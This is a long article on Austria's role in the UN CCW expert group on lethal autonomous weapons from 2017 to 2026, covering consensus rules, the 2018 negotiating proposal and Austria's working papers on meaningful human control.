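# Austria in the UN Expert Group on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, 2017–2026

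## The expert group, its consensus rule and Austria's starting position

Since 2017, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in a group of experts that meets in Geneva. Austria has pressed for a binding treaty there, and joined other states in proposing that negotiations begin in 2018 and again in October 2026. Both proposals failed. The CCW conference that ended on 21 November 2026 extended the talks to 2028 with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

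In common usage, a lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that selects targets and uses force against them without human intervention. States dispute the exact definition, and some have cited this as a reason not to negotiate yet.

### The Convention and its protocols

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general and procedural clauses, while separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the protocols to two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. These rules forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or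 unnecessary suffering. Five protocols apply them to fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

States that have joined the CCW are called High Contracting Parties. There were 128 in November 2026, according to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Under Article 4, a state must accept at least two of the Convention's protocols when it joins and may accept others later. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. It binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes a new protocol can let the others adopt it and stay outside. In 2016 the Convention had 123 parties and the protocol on explosive remnants of war had 91, according to the United Nations'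 *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

### From informal talks to an expert group

The issue of autonomous weapons reached the CCW in 2013. By then two successive UN special rapporteurs on extrajudicial executions had warned about lethal robots, and Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had called for a treaty to ban them. Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take up the issue, as Blanchard and Goussac recount, and the parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. These meetings committed nobody to anything, since the chairs reported on their own responsibility and the parties only took note of the reports.

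At their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons and the new technologies behind them. Review conferences are held about every five years and set the course of work. The group is "open-ended", which means that any party may take part; signatories, other states, international organisations and campaigners may also attend. The parties gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and appointed Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. They asked the group to report to their meeting that November, but did not ask it to negotiate anything.

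The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Governments made statements, and outside experts spoke on panels, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and speakers from Google DeepMind and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, wrote a running account for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants a ban. According to that account, most states thought a legally binding instrument was the best option, and at least twenty of them wanted it to be a ban. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. France and Germany preferred a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force, but the United States did not support that either.

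Acheson also noticed that the objections were circular. The British delegation thought it was too early to ban weapons that nobody had defined, and the Israeli delegation thought it was too early to define them. Where every state has to agree, two such objections are enough to prevent treaty negotiations from starting.

### How a decision is made

The expert group cannot open treaty negotiations. It debates, its chair drafts a report with conclusions and recommendations, and the group adopts the report. The report then goes to the parties' annual meeting or, in a review year, to the Review Conference. There the parties decide whether the group continues, for how many days, and whether its mandate is to discuss a subject, formulate elements of an instrument or negotiate one. A single state can block a recommendation by rejecting its wording in the group's report or by objecting later, when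 the parties take up the mandate.

At their meeting of 22 to 24 November 2017, the parties gave the expert group another ten days for 2018. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the chair had consulted on a possible agenda item about the use of conventional weapons where civilians are concentrated, and then presented a revised agenda. The parties did not reach consensus on it, so they used the version from August. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in 2024 a single state, Russia, held up business at an even earlier stage. It would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, so the parties held their three-day annual meeting informally.

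The written rules on consensus are thinner than this practice suggests. The requirement is explicit for the expert group, which the parties decided in 2017 "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". It is much less explicit for the parties' own conferences. Article 8 of the Convention, which governs amendments and new protocols, does not contain the word "consensus". The decision-making chapter of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) consists of one sentence, Rule 34, which only refers the reader back to Article 8.

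In 2011, just after the parties had agreed to use the 2006 rules again, Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, examined the consequences on the blog *Disarmament Insight*. He concluded that adopting a new protocol requires consensus, because under Article 8 states must adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and they adopted the Convention by consensus. He found no rule requiring consensus for lesser decisions, such as which of two drafts to work on. He also noted that some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980. They went along with adoption by consensus only because they had so few objections to the text, and did not think they were settling the question for good.

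The same argument should cover a mandate to negotiate, which is a decision to start work and not the adoption of a protocol. The 2006 rules also require a conference to decide some matters on the spot, such as an appeal against the president's ruling, a motion to close a debate, or whether the conference is competent to adopt a proposal. Caughley thought a party could use a competence motion to force a choice between rival texts. But the rules don't specify the majority needed to carry such a motion, so whoever called the first vote would also start a dispute about how to count it.

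The written rules leave a gap, which custom fills. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes consensus as the traditional aim of UN disarmament negotiations, whatever the formal rules of the body concerned. A vote on a mandate would be defensible under the written rules but would break with this custom, and the states that rely on the custom would certainly contest it.

### What consensus buys and what it costs

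The argument for consensus is that it helps bring the major military powers into a treaty. The preamble to the Convention stresses that all states should preferably join, "especially the militarily significant States". Because no state has to accept a protocol, a rule that the major military powers reject may not bind the states that make and use the weapon. Caughley, who wanted more room for voting, still granted that consensus, properly applied, encourages compromise and brings the widest acceptance. Supporters of a treaty also have a tactical reason to work within the CCW. Interviewees told Blanchard and Goussac that a small group of mostly Western states regards it as the only forum in which to discuss autonomous weapons, and supporters have apparently kept their work elsewhere modest to avoid losing those states.

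The parties to the Convention have adopted no new protocol since November 2003, when they added one on explosive remnants of war. In *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule, because it lets one country block a proposal, and says a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the 2021 Review Conference. Reaching Critical Will went further in its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, arguing that states had used consensus as a veto for years and should move the issue of autonomous weapons to a more democratic forum. Both organisations want a ban, so neither is neutral, but the lack of new protocols is a matter of record.

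Caughley's own objection was that without the prospect of a vote, a state can hold out with no consequences. That prospect gives delegates a reason to settle, and the compromise they reach tends to be better.

Requiring consensus on the final text of a protocol is clearly useful because it shows that the states whose conduct matters can accept the rules. Requiring consensus to begin negotiating is harder to defend on the same ground. A state that lets talks begin can still object to the text, and if the text passes, it can still decline to accept the protocol. A veto at the outset protects a state's interest in having no negotiation. That interest may be real, since a treaty can discredit a weapon even among states that never join it, but it has little to do with keeping states involved.

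### The request for a negotiating conference

Article 8 of the CCW allows a conference on a new protocol to be convened even if some parties object. Under paragraph 2, any party may propose an additional protocol on a category of weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. It sends the proposal to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (official keeper), who notifies all parties and asks whether they want a conference to consider it. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General must promptly convene the conference and invite all states, including those outside the CCW.

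The minimum of eighteen made sense for a treaty that needed only twenty members to enter into force. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, the figure Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, gives in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). In August 2026 the coalition recommended this route if the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate. It also counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft text, one more than needed. However, a general declaration in Geneva is a lighter commitment than agreeing in writing to a conference that the United States and Russia may oppose.

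The route removes the veto over starting negotiations but not the veto over adopting a protocol. A conference under paragraph 2 may agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", and it must adopt them in the same manner as the Convention. This is usually read as requiring consensus, and because states outside the CCW may also take part, more states could object. A determined majority could try to argue that the drafters of 1980 left the point open, but Caughley, who did not favour a strict consensus rule, considered it clear that a new protocol needs consensus.

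The majority would gain a negotiation over a draft text, which the objecting states would have to oppose in public. If those states blocked it, the others could adopt the nearly finished treaty elsewhere.

### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2011

Austria had already seen the push for a treaty on cluster munitions move outside the CCW. Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller explosives over an area. Some of these don't go off at first and can kill people later. In October 2006, ahead of the Third Review Conference, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the parties to set up an open-ended expert group "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument" on the humanitarian harm that these weapons cause. Human Rights Watch's reprint of the one-sentence *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* lists twenty more states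 that formally supported it, including Germany, Italy and Switzerland.

The conference did not adopt the proposal. A group of willing states led by Norway then negotiated outside the CCW, where objecting powers could not block them, and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, about two years after the proposal.

The CCW parties kept discussing cluster munitions regardless, and by 2011 they had two drafts, neither of which became a protocol. Disarmament Insight compared them. The draft by the expert group's chair would largely have banned munitions that were more than thirty years old and of doubtful military value. Many parties liked it because it might draw in major producers and users for whom the 2008 treaty went too far. Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed an alternative designed to be compatible with the 2008 treaty. Most states that had joined or signed that treaty opposed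 a CCW protocol or were indifferent to it, because they expected it to be weaker than the standard they had already accepted.

Both sides of the consensus debate can cite this episode. Leaving the CCW quickly produced a real prohibition, but important producers and users stayed out of it. The draft negotiated within the CCW was mild enough to interest some of those states, but it still failed. The episode is a weak guide to autonomous weapons because cluster munitions were already familiar in 2006 and had a long record of victims, whereas in 2017 France and Italy were still telling the expert group that autonomous weapons belonged to the future.

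Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the six sponsors of 2006, used the same method again in October 2026, when they and three other states proposed a negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

### Austria in November 2017

Austria spoke twice at the expert group's first session, in the general exchange of views on 13 November and in the debate on the way ahead on 16 November, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017).

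At the parties' meeting a week later, Austria spoke in the general debate, on incendiary weapons, and on the use of conventional weapons where civilians are concentrated. The United Nations record lists twenty-one delegations that discussed the expert group's report, including Brazil and Chile but not Austria. By Acheson's account, Brazil and Chile had also stated their positions in the expert group on 15 November. Chile saw a critical mass of states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Brazil wanted such an instrument too, but would not rule out a political declaration if it helped states to agree on a definition and to affirm that humanitarian law applies. In 2018 Austria joined Brazil and Chile in proposing a mandate to negotiate.

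## The 2018 proposal with Brazil and Chile and how it was blocked

Austria called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on 9 April 2018, the first day of the expert group's second session. *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists it under that date among 26 states that wanted a ban. China joined the list four days later, but it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, describes Austria as the first European state to support a ban, which is true if the Holy See, which had supported one in 2014, is not counted.

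At the same session, Austria and other states proposed that the parties agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) counted at least 32 states that wanted new international law and about a dozen that opposed it. The opponents included Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden, so Austria disagreed with several of its European Union partners. Human Rights Watch put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at more than 100 by July. The higher figure presumably includes members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries that had called for such an instrument in a joint paper. A government commits itself to rather less through a bloc's paper than by asking for a treaty in its own name.

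### The text of the proposal

Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted their proposal to the August session. UNODA lists it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7, a proposal for a mandate to negotiate an instrument addressing the "Legal, Humanitarian and Ethical concerns" that the technology raises. The title follows that of the 2006 proposal on cluster munitions, which mentioned only humanitarian concerns.

The operative part of the proposal is a single sentence, which the chair reproduced in an annex to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Under it, the parties would decide at their November meeting to set up another open-ended expert group to negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control over critical functions ...". The critical functions are selecting a target and using force against it. The sponsors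 did not exempt the group from consensus, specify that the instrument should be a protocol to the CCW, or set a deadline.

The three sponsors chose a positive duty to keep human control over the critical functions. Delegations had also discussed two other forms of binding rules, a comprehensive ban and a mix of prohibitions and restrictions like those in the existing protocols. The sponsors' sentence does not contain the word "ban", but its effect could come close to one, because if the law requires human control over targeting, a weapon that operates without it is unlawful. Governments that disliked the idea of banning a technology could support the wording, and so could campaigners who wanted a ban. Human Rights Watch (2018) backed the proposal and asked for negotiations to begin in 2019.

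The sponsors also did not define autonomous weapons. In April the chair, Ambassador Gill, had offered four ways of characterising them, but according to Boulanin and colleagues states could not agree on any. Delegations also pointed out a weakness in technical thresholds, since a machine that is highly autonomous in most respects can leave targeting to a person, while a much simpler one can select its own targets. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria argued that states should concentrate on human control and not on the technicalities of autonomy.

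This only moved the problem of definition. One presenter told the group about an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years. Its crew chooses only the target area. The warhead contains two munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. A munition strikes if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can stop the munitions once they are released. Two states had approved the weapon in legal reviews. Negotiators would have had to decide whether choosing the area amounts to meaningful control, and the proposal contained no test for this.

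States would also have had to agree on terminology. The chair's list of possible terms included "substantive", "appropriate" and "sufficient" as alternatives to "meaningful", and "judgment", "supervision" and "involvement" as alternatives to "control". *Effectuating our intention* (Acheson 2018) reported that the United States called the concept of meaningful human control "divisive". The US delegation preferred to speak of human judgment, and thought the appropriate level would vary with the weapon and its surroundings. It wanted the machine to carry out the intention of its commander and operator, and thought engineering, testing and training could ensure this. On this view, a person need not control each selection of a target.

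### The French and German declaration and the other options

France and Germany had proposed a political declaration at the first session in November 2017, in a paper that Reaching Critical Will lists as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4. States would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct, confidence-building measures and a way of reviewing new technology could follow. France and Germany argued that the declaration would send a strong political signal, leave time for deeper discussion and offer a compromise between supporters and opponents of a treaty.

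*New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) lists ten other states that seemed to support a declaration, including Ireland and Sweden, which had joined Austria in the 2006 cluster munitions proposal. The United Kingdom was open to discussing one. Some supporters saw a declaration as a step towards a treaty, so it was less of a rival to the Austrian proposal than it first appears.

Acheson doubted that a political declaration would be any easier to obtain than a treaty, because states would disagree over its terms too, and the United States and Russia would reject both. The compromise failed because the states it was meant to win over opposed even a declaration. The American delegation confirmed its opposition on 29 August, when Joshua Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, told the group that negotiations on a binding instrument, a political declaration or a code of conduct would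 all be "premature", according to Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*.

Germany also proposed a smaller change, which would have kept the existing mandate and added a focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". This would have obliged the group to aim for some result without committing anyone to a treaty or even a declaration. The last option was to continue the discussions as before, which Israel and Japan preferred and the United States and Russia were willing to accept.

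### The August session

The expert group met from 27 to 31 August 2018. On Wednesday evening, after the debate on these options, Gill circulated draft conclusions that would renew the existing mandate for ten days in 2019. Delegations spent Thursday on the draft and left the recommendation on future work until the end. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Cuba refused to accept a simple renewal. Acheson thought that evening that the group might still settle on a slightly stronger mandate, with the options for a treaty, a declaration and better weapons reviews annexed.

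The proposal was not adopted. The talks ran until after 1 a.m. on Saturday, 1 September, and ended with a recommendation to continue under the existing mandate. Acheson (2018) wrote in *Mind the downward spiral* that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had blocked anything more. Australia's position is unclear, because Acheson had listed it on Wednesday, 29 August, among the apparent supporters of a declaration.

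The proposal takes up one sentence in the part of the report that the group adopted by consensus. That sentence does not name the sponsors and omits the word "meaningful". The sponsors' exact wording appears only in the annex, which Gill issued on his own responsibility.

### The case against a treaty

The five states argued that it was too early to act. Russia set out its reasons in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a paper for the April session. It maintained that no lethal autonomous weapons were yet in operation and that the discussion was speculative without a working definition. It argued that existing highly automated systems should not count, since they often worked better than a human controller and armies should keep them. Russia accepted that humans must retain control over the machine, but doubted that anyone could develop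 criteria for a "significant" degree of control and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

Acheson replied that a preventive treaty has to come before the weapon. Russia's position could also keep a new weapon from ever being negotiated, since it treats weapons as too speculative to regulate before they exist and excludes existing systems from the discussion. Russia would presumably answer that only weapons with "advanced" artificial intelligence count as too speculative, but its paper gives no test for when a system is advanced enough.

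A second argument was that existing law is sufficient. Acheson summarised the American and Russian position as "apply and comply", meaning that states should acknowledge that the law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons and then obey it. Ayman Sorour, of the non-governmental organisation Protection, replied that states taking this position had violated the law in recent conflicts, such as those in Syria and Yemen. This is a reason to distrust their assurances, but a weak argument for a new treaty, which they could also violate.

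The better reply is that existing law may not require human control. Its rules on distinction and proportionality govern who may be attacked and with how much incidental harm. Delegations acknowledged in 2018 that the law does not expressly mention human control, though some thought the duty to comply with it implied such a requirement. If a machine could follow the rules reliably enough, existing law might permit it to select human targets on its own. Austria would still object, because it holds that machines should not make decisions over life and death at all. Whether current law is sufficient therefore depends on whether one wants it to prevent bad targeting or to keep the decision with a person.

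The United States also argued that a ban could cost civilian lives. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon* (2018) contains examples of five ways in which automation might protect civilians:

- munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time;
- software can search surveillance video and help commanders to notice civilians;
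- better modelling can predict the damage from a strike;
- automated guidance and targeting can make weapons more accurate, so that a smaller warhead will do;
- robots and automatic defences can reduce the need for soldiers under fire to shoot back at once.

The paper ends with an appeal to encourage such innovation and not to stigmatise or ban it.

Much of this is compatible with the Austrian proposal. The paper describes a bridge in Vietnam that survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This example shows the value of precision, but aircrews had chosen the bridge as the target. Video analysis and damage estimates likewise inform a human decision. The harder cases are the sensor-fuzed weapon, whose submunitions find and attack armoured vehicles, and automatic defences against incoming rockets and mortar shells. A treaty might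 restrict these, depending on how it defined meaningful control, so the United States had a real interest at stake.

Klare also saw a motive outside the humanitarian argument. Senior American officials considered leadership in artificial intelligence and robotics essential to competing with China and Russia. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had told a Senate committee in April that the country needed research into advanced autonomous systems to regain its military edge.

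### Ethics and human rights in the 2018 text

Austria had more success with the conclusions than with the mandate. On the Thursday, some delegations suggested that the text recognise only military and technical expertise as relevant. Austria and others insisted that legal and ethical expertise was also essential. In the final negotiation, Austria and Costa Rica pressed for references to ethics and human rights, while the United States and Russia argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons.

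Austria got the reference to ethics it wanted, but not the one to human rights. The group affirmed that international law, in particular the UN Charter and humanitarian law, and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work. It also recommended independent ethics reviews in weapons research "where feasible and appropriate". Because the adopted conclusions do not mention human rights, opponents of the reference avoided conceding the point, though supporters can still appeal to the general references to international law.

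The group also adopted ten "possible guiding principles". One was that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico had refused any principle that referred to the technology's benefits. The final list contains a milder principle that states should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law. Another principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue, which helped states that wanted to keep the issue out of forums that decide by vote.

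### Seven days instead of ten

The parties took up the group's recommendation at their annual meeting of 21 to 23 November 2018. Austria, Brazil and Chile still wanted negotiations, but the parties were now arguing over how many days to meet in 2019. The expert group had recommended ten days of talks. Some states asked for twenty, and Russia insisted on fewer than ten. The meeting ended at five minutes to midnight on the Friday with an agreement on seven days, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), which adds that no state other than Russia had sought the cut.

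None of the 88 states present objected to continuing the discussions. But without a new decision there would be no meetings, so a state content with few or none could hold out for the number of days it wanted. Supporters of a treaty had to accept seven days or risk having no talks in 2019.

### Austria's answer in March 2019 and the eleventh principle

At the first session of 2019, in March, Austria (2019) replied to the claim that autonomous weapons might have benefits. It argued that states had to weigh any military value against the risks, and drew attention to the data such weapons depend on. Accurate information is scarce in war because conditions change constantly, communications fail, and the parties have reasons to withhold what they know. A system built on incomplete data may be biased, and one that keeps learning can multiply an early mistake.

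Austria's other concern was the "black box", a system whose conclusions people cannot explain. If nobody can determine why a weapon selected a target, it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for the attack. Austria therefore wanted operators to understand a weapon's target profiles, which it uses to recognise what it may attack, and considered systems that change their own profiles unacceptable. It also cited the Martens clause in the CCW's preamble, which invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases no treaty covers.

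This is a partial answer to the American paper. Poor data is a strong objection to a weapon that must tell a fighter from a civilian in a town, but a much weaker one to a system that shoots down mortar shells. Better data and more transparent software would also weaken the objection. Austria's moral objection does not depend on the state of the technology, though it will not persuade a government that judges weapons by the number of civilians they kill.

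The group met again on 20 and 21 August 2019 and added an eleventh guiding principle, on the interaction between humans and machines. Under the principle, this interaction may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The principle omits the phrase "human control", to which France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected most vocally, according to Reaching Critical Will. They would accept only "consideration of the human element" in the report. France objected even though its declaration with Germany would have affirmed human control.

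In the early hours of 22 August the American delegation offered to discuss human control in future. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany and others replied that they expected it to be a key focus the following year. The parties endorsed the eleven principles that November and gave the group two years to work on a "normative and operational framework". Human Rights Watch had objected to this phrase because it could mean a binding instrument or something else, but that ambiguity is probably why everyone could accept it.

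### Hybrid meetings and the Sixth Review Conference

The group then lost much of its time to the pandemic. In September 2020 it held a session with some delegates in Geneva and others online. Russia objected to this hybrid format, and the second session planned for that year did not take place. Formal sessions resumed only in August 2021, four months before the Review Conference for which the group was supposed to prepare recommendations.

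Russia's position had, if anything, hardened. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, dated 27 September 2021, Russia opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium, and considered even talks on rules of conduct premature. It rejected "meaningful human control", saying the concept was generally not relevant to the law and would politicise the discussion. It also denied that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience or human rights could by themselves justify restrictions on a weapon, which contradicted Austria's earlier use of the Martens clause. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* traces the same position through later submissions, in which Russia held that humans must remain responsible for lethal force but that each state decides how to exercise control.

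The two sides might have built on one point in the Russian paper. Russia accepted that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration of use and area of operation could make it more predictable and help keep its use lawful. These limits are practical ways of keeping a weapon under control, but Russia presented them as good practice rather than as terms for a treaty.

The group's last session before the Sixth Review Conference ended on 8 December 2021 without agreement on substantive recommendations. The conference met from 13 to 17 December with no agreed framework to adopt, and it did not open negotiations. The parties declared that they would intensify their efforts and gave the expert group ten more meeting days in 2022. They asked it to consider proposals and develop possible measures by consensus, taking the CCW's existing protocols as one example. Austria and its partners could now propose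 what a protocol should contain, but the group still had no mandate to negotiate one.

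## The rules Austria proposed in its working papers, 2020–2025

Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty on meaningful human control in 2018 without explaining what would make control meaningful. Austria worked out an answer in the papers it submitted from 2020 on, some with other states and some alone. Its answer began as a description of control and developed into a set of bans and limits.

### The joint commentary of 2020

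In 2020 governments sent the expert group commentaries on its 2019 guiding principles. Austria submitted its own and signed a joint one with Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. The nine states judged control partly by what people can still do after switching a weapon on. They said someone must be able to supervise it, prevent it from redefining its mission without human approval, and interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions. Ireland cited the joint commentary at the September session, and Human Rights Watch reproduced passages from it in a report on the meeting.

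The nine states also wanted to limit the area and time in which a weapon could operate. A commander who approves an attack has assessed its legality for one place and a limited period. If the weapon travels further or searches for longer, it operates in conditions that nobody has assessed. Austria told the same session that weapons must be predictable and reliable because people cannot otherwise estimate what a particular use of force will do.

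By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful" human control. The United States argued in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that humanitarian law contains no requirement of human control as such. It wanted the group to clarify what existing law requires, since this might show whether states disagreed about new rules or only about the meaning of the old ones. Starting there is reasonable, but it postpones any decision on a treaty until states agree on how to read the current law.

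### The 2022 paper by 23 parties

After the 2021 talks failed, Austria joined a larger group of states. The group's *Working paper* (Argentina and 22 other states, 2022, CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.4) sets out what states now call the two-tier approach. The sponsors would prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements. They would permit the others within limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Operators would need to be well informed and able to step in and deactivate the weapon.

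Every state that has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are legal. The sponsors wanted to strengthen these reviews but considered them an insufficient alternative to new rules. They also welcomed voluntary exchanges of good practice, provided these did not replace international rules.

The paper's wording is more cautious than Austria's own and does not include the phrases "meaningful human control" or "legally binding". In the sponsors' view, weapons that select and engage targets without any human control are unlawful and "questionable from an ethical point of view", particularly with regard to human dignity. The sponsors did not propose a separate ban on weapons that target people. Austria's next paper without co-sponsors went further.

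### Austria's paper of 2023

The *Revised working paper* (2023), just over a page long, contains Austria's most precise rules. They apply to any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions, whatever the technology. Austria proposed three duties for the people who authorise the use of such a system.

They must have an "adequate functional understanding" of the system, which means knowing which circumstances will cause it to apply force, including any in which that force would be unintended. This presumably does not require a commander to be able to read the software. They must also be able to trace the outcome back to human agency.

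They must assess the context by comparing those triggers with the surroundings and the time and duration of use. A heat sensor that distinguishes vehicles well on an empty plain may be useless on a road full of refugees' cars.

Under Austria's proposals, the weapon's users must also limit the duration, area and number of engagements as far as necessary to judge the likely outcome. They must be able to readjust, interrupt or deactivate the weapon if it would otherwise continue operating outside the context they assessed.

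Austria would ban systems that cannot meet all three conditions, because people could not adequately explain, predict or control their effects. Since the conditions describe what people must do, the sensible reading is that the ban covers weapons nobody could use in compliance with them. If a commander could have used a weapon in compliance but failed to, the commander has broken the rules but the weapon remains lawful.

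This gives negotiators a way to approach the artillery munition that troubled the expert group in 2018. The munition scans a small circle and then destroys itself, so it has little chance of leaving the context its crew assessed. It would pass on a generous reading but fail on a strict one, because nobody can stop it after release, even if a bus drives into the circle.

Austria also proposed banning autonomous weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. The phrase "in a manner" could mean that a machine violates human dignity whenever it selects a person as a target, or only when it does so in certain ways. Human Rights Watch and its allies proposed a clearer rule, which would ban all systems that use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent people as targets.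 Austria's wording is easier for a hesitant government to accept, but it would leave the hardest decision, whether autonomous weapons may ever target people, to whoever interprets the treaty.

### What Austria added in 2024

Austria submitted another working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.4, to the March 2024 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. It referred to this paper and its 2023 paper in the views it sent to the UN Secretary-General that year. In those views, Austria (2024) kept both bans and stated that all other autonomous weapons should be regulated to ensure meaningful human control. The possible limits it listed included the type of target, unlike those in the 2023 paper. It also wanted the operator to be able to assess, morally as well as legally, the foreseeable effects of an attack.

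In the submission, Austria also asked for rules on data quality, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and "automation bias", the tendency of people to trust a machine's proposals without checking them. It argued for dropping the word "lethal", because humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death. It also wanted human rights law and international criminal law to be considered alongside humanitarian law, since police forces and armed groups may well use such weapons outside armed conflict.

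### An illustration: a ship's missile defence and a loitering munition

Two weapons can illustrate how the rules would work. The first is a ship's missile defence such as Phalanx or Aegis. The second is a loitering munition that circles over an area and attacks anyone who matches its sensor profile of an armed person. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and loitering munitions of the Harpy class among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. The Harpy homes in on radar, so the second weapon is hypothetical. The assessments are not Austria's own.

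| Austria's rule | Ship's missile defence | Loitering munition aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what triggers force | Likely to pass: the trigger is a fast object approaching the ship | Doubtful: the crew knows the profile but not who will match it |
| Assess the context | Passes on the open sea; harder near civilian air traffic | Difficult: a fighter may surrender, or a farmer may carry a rifle |
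| Limit duration, area and engagements | Passes if the crew activates it only under threat | Possible, but a long search weakens the original assessment |
| Be able to interrupt or deactivate | Passes: the crew is on board | Passes only while the communication link works |
| No targeting of people that violates dignity | Passes against missiles; unclear against crewed aircraft | Fails if selection by profile is itself a violation |
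| Probable result | Permitted, with limits | Banned |

The missile defence system stays in the lower tier only while its task is narrow. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, compared a system that intercepts incoming munitions with one that also fires back at their source. Engineers can build much of the control over an interceptor into its design, because almost anything that flies at the ship fast enough is a threat. They cannot know in advance what will be near an enemy launcher, so someone would have to assess the site for each counterattack.

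If the commander restricts the munition to ten minutes over a trench that only soldiers occupy, and keeps a reliable link to it, it might satisfy all the conditions on control. Austria's proposed rules could then ban it only under the dignity rule, and only if "in a manner" covers every use of a sensor to select a person.

### The chair's rolling text

At their 2023 meeting the parties strengthened the expert group's mandate, asking it to formulate a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024, collected these elements in a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The first version, of July 2024, characterised the weapon much as Austria did, as one that can select and engage a target after activation without further human intervention. Article 36 (2024), a British disarmament organisation,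 welcomed the wording.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, follows the two-tier approach. It prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, which resembles Austria's ban on systems that people cannot predict or control. For other weapons, it includes the four limits Austria had listed: types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, a point from the nine-state commentary of 2020. Users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, but a self-destruct mechanism is an acceptable alternative, so the artillery munition could comply more easily than under Austria's rules.

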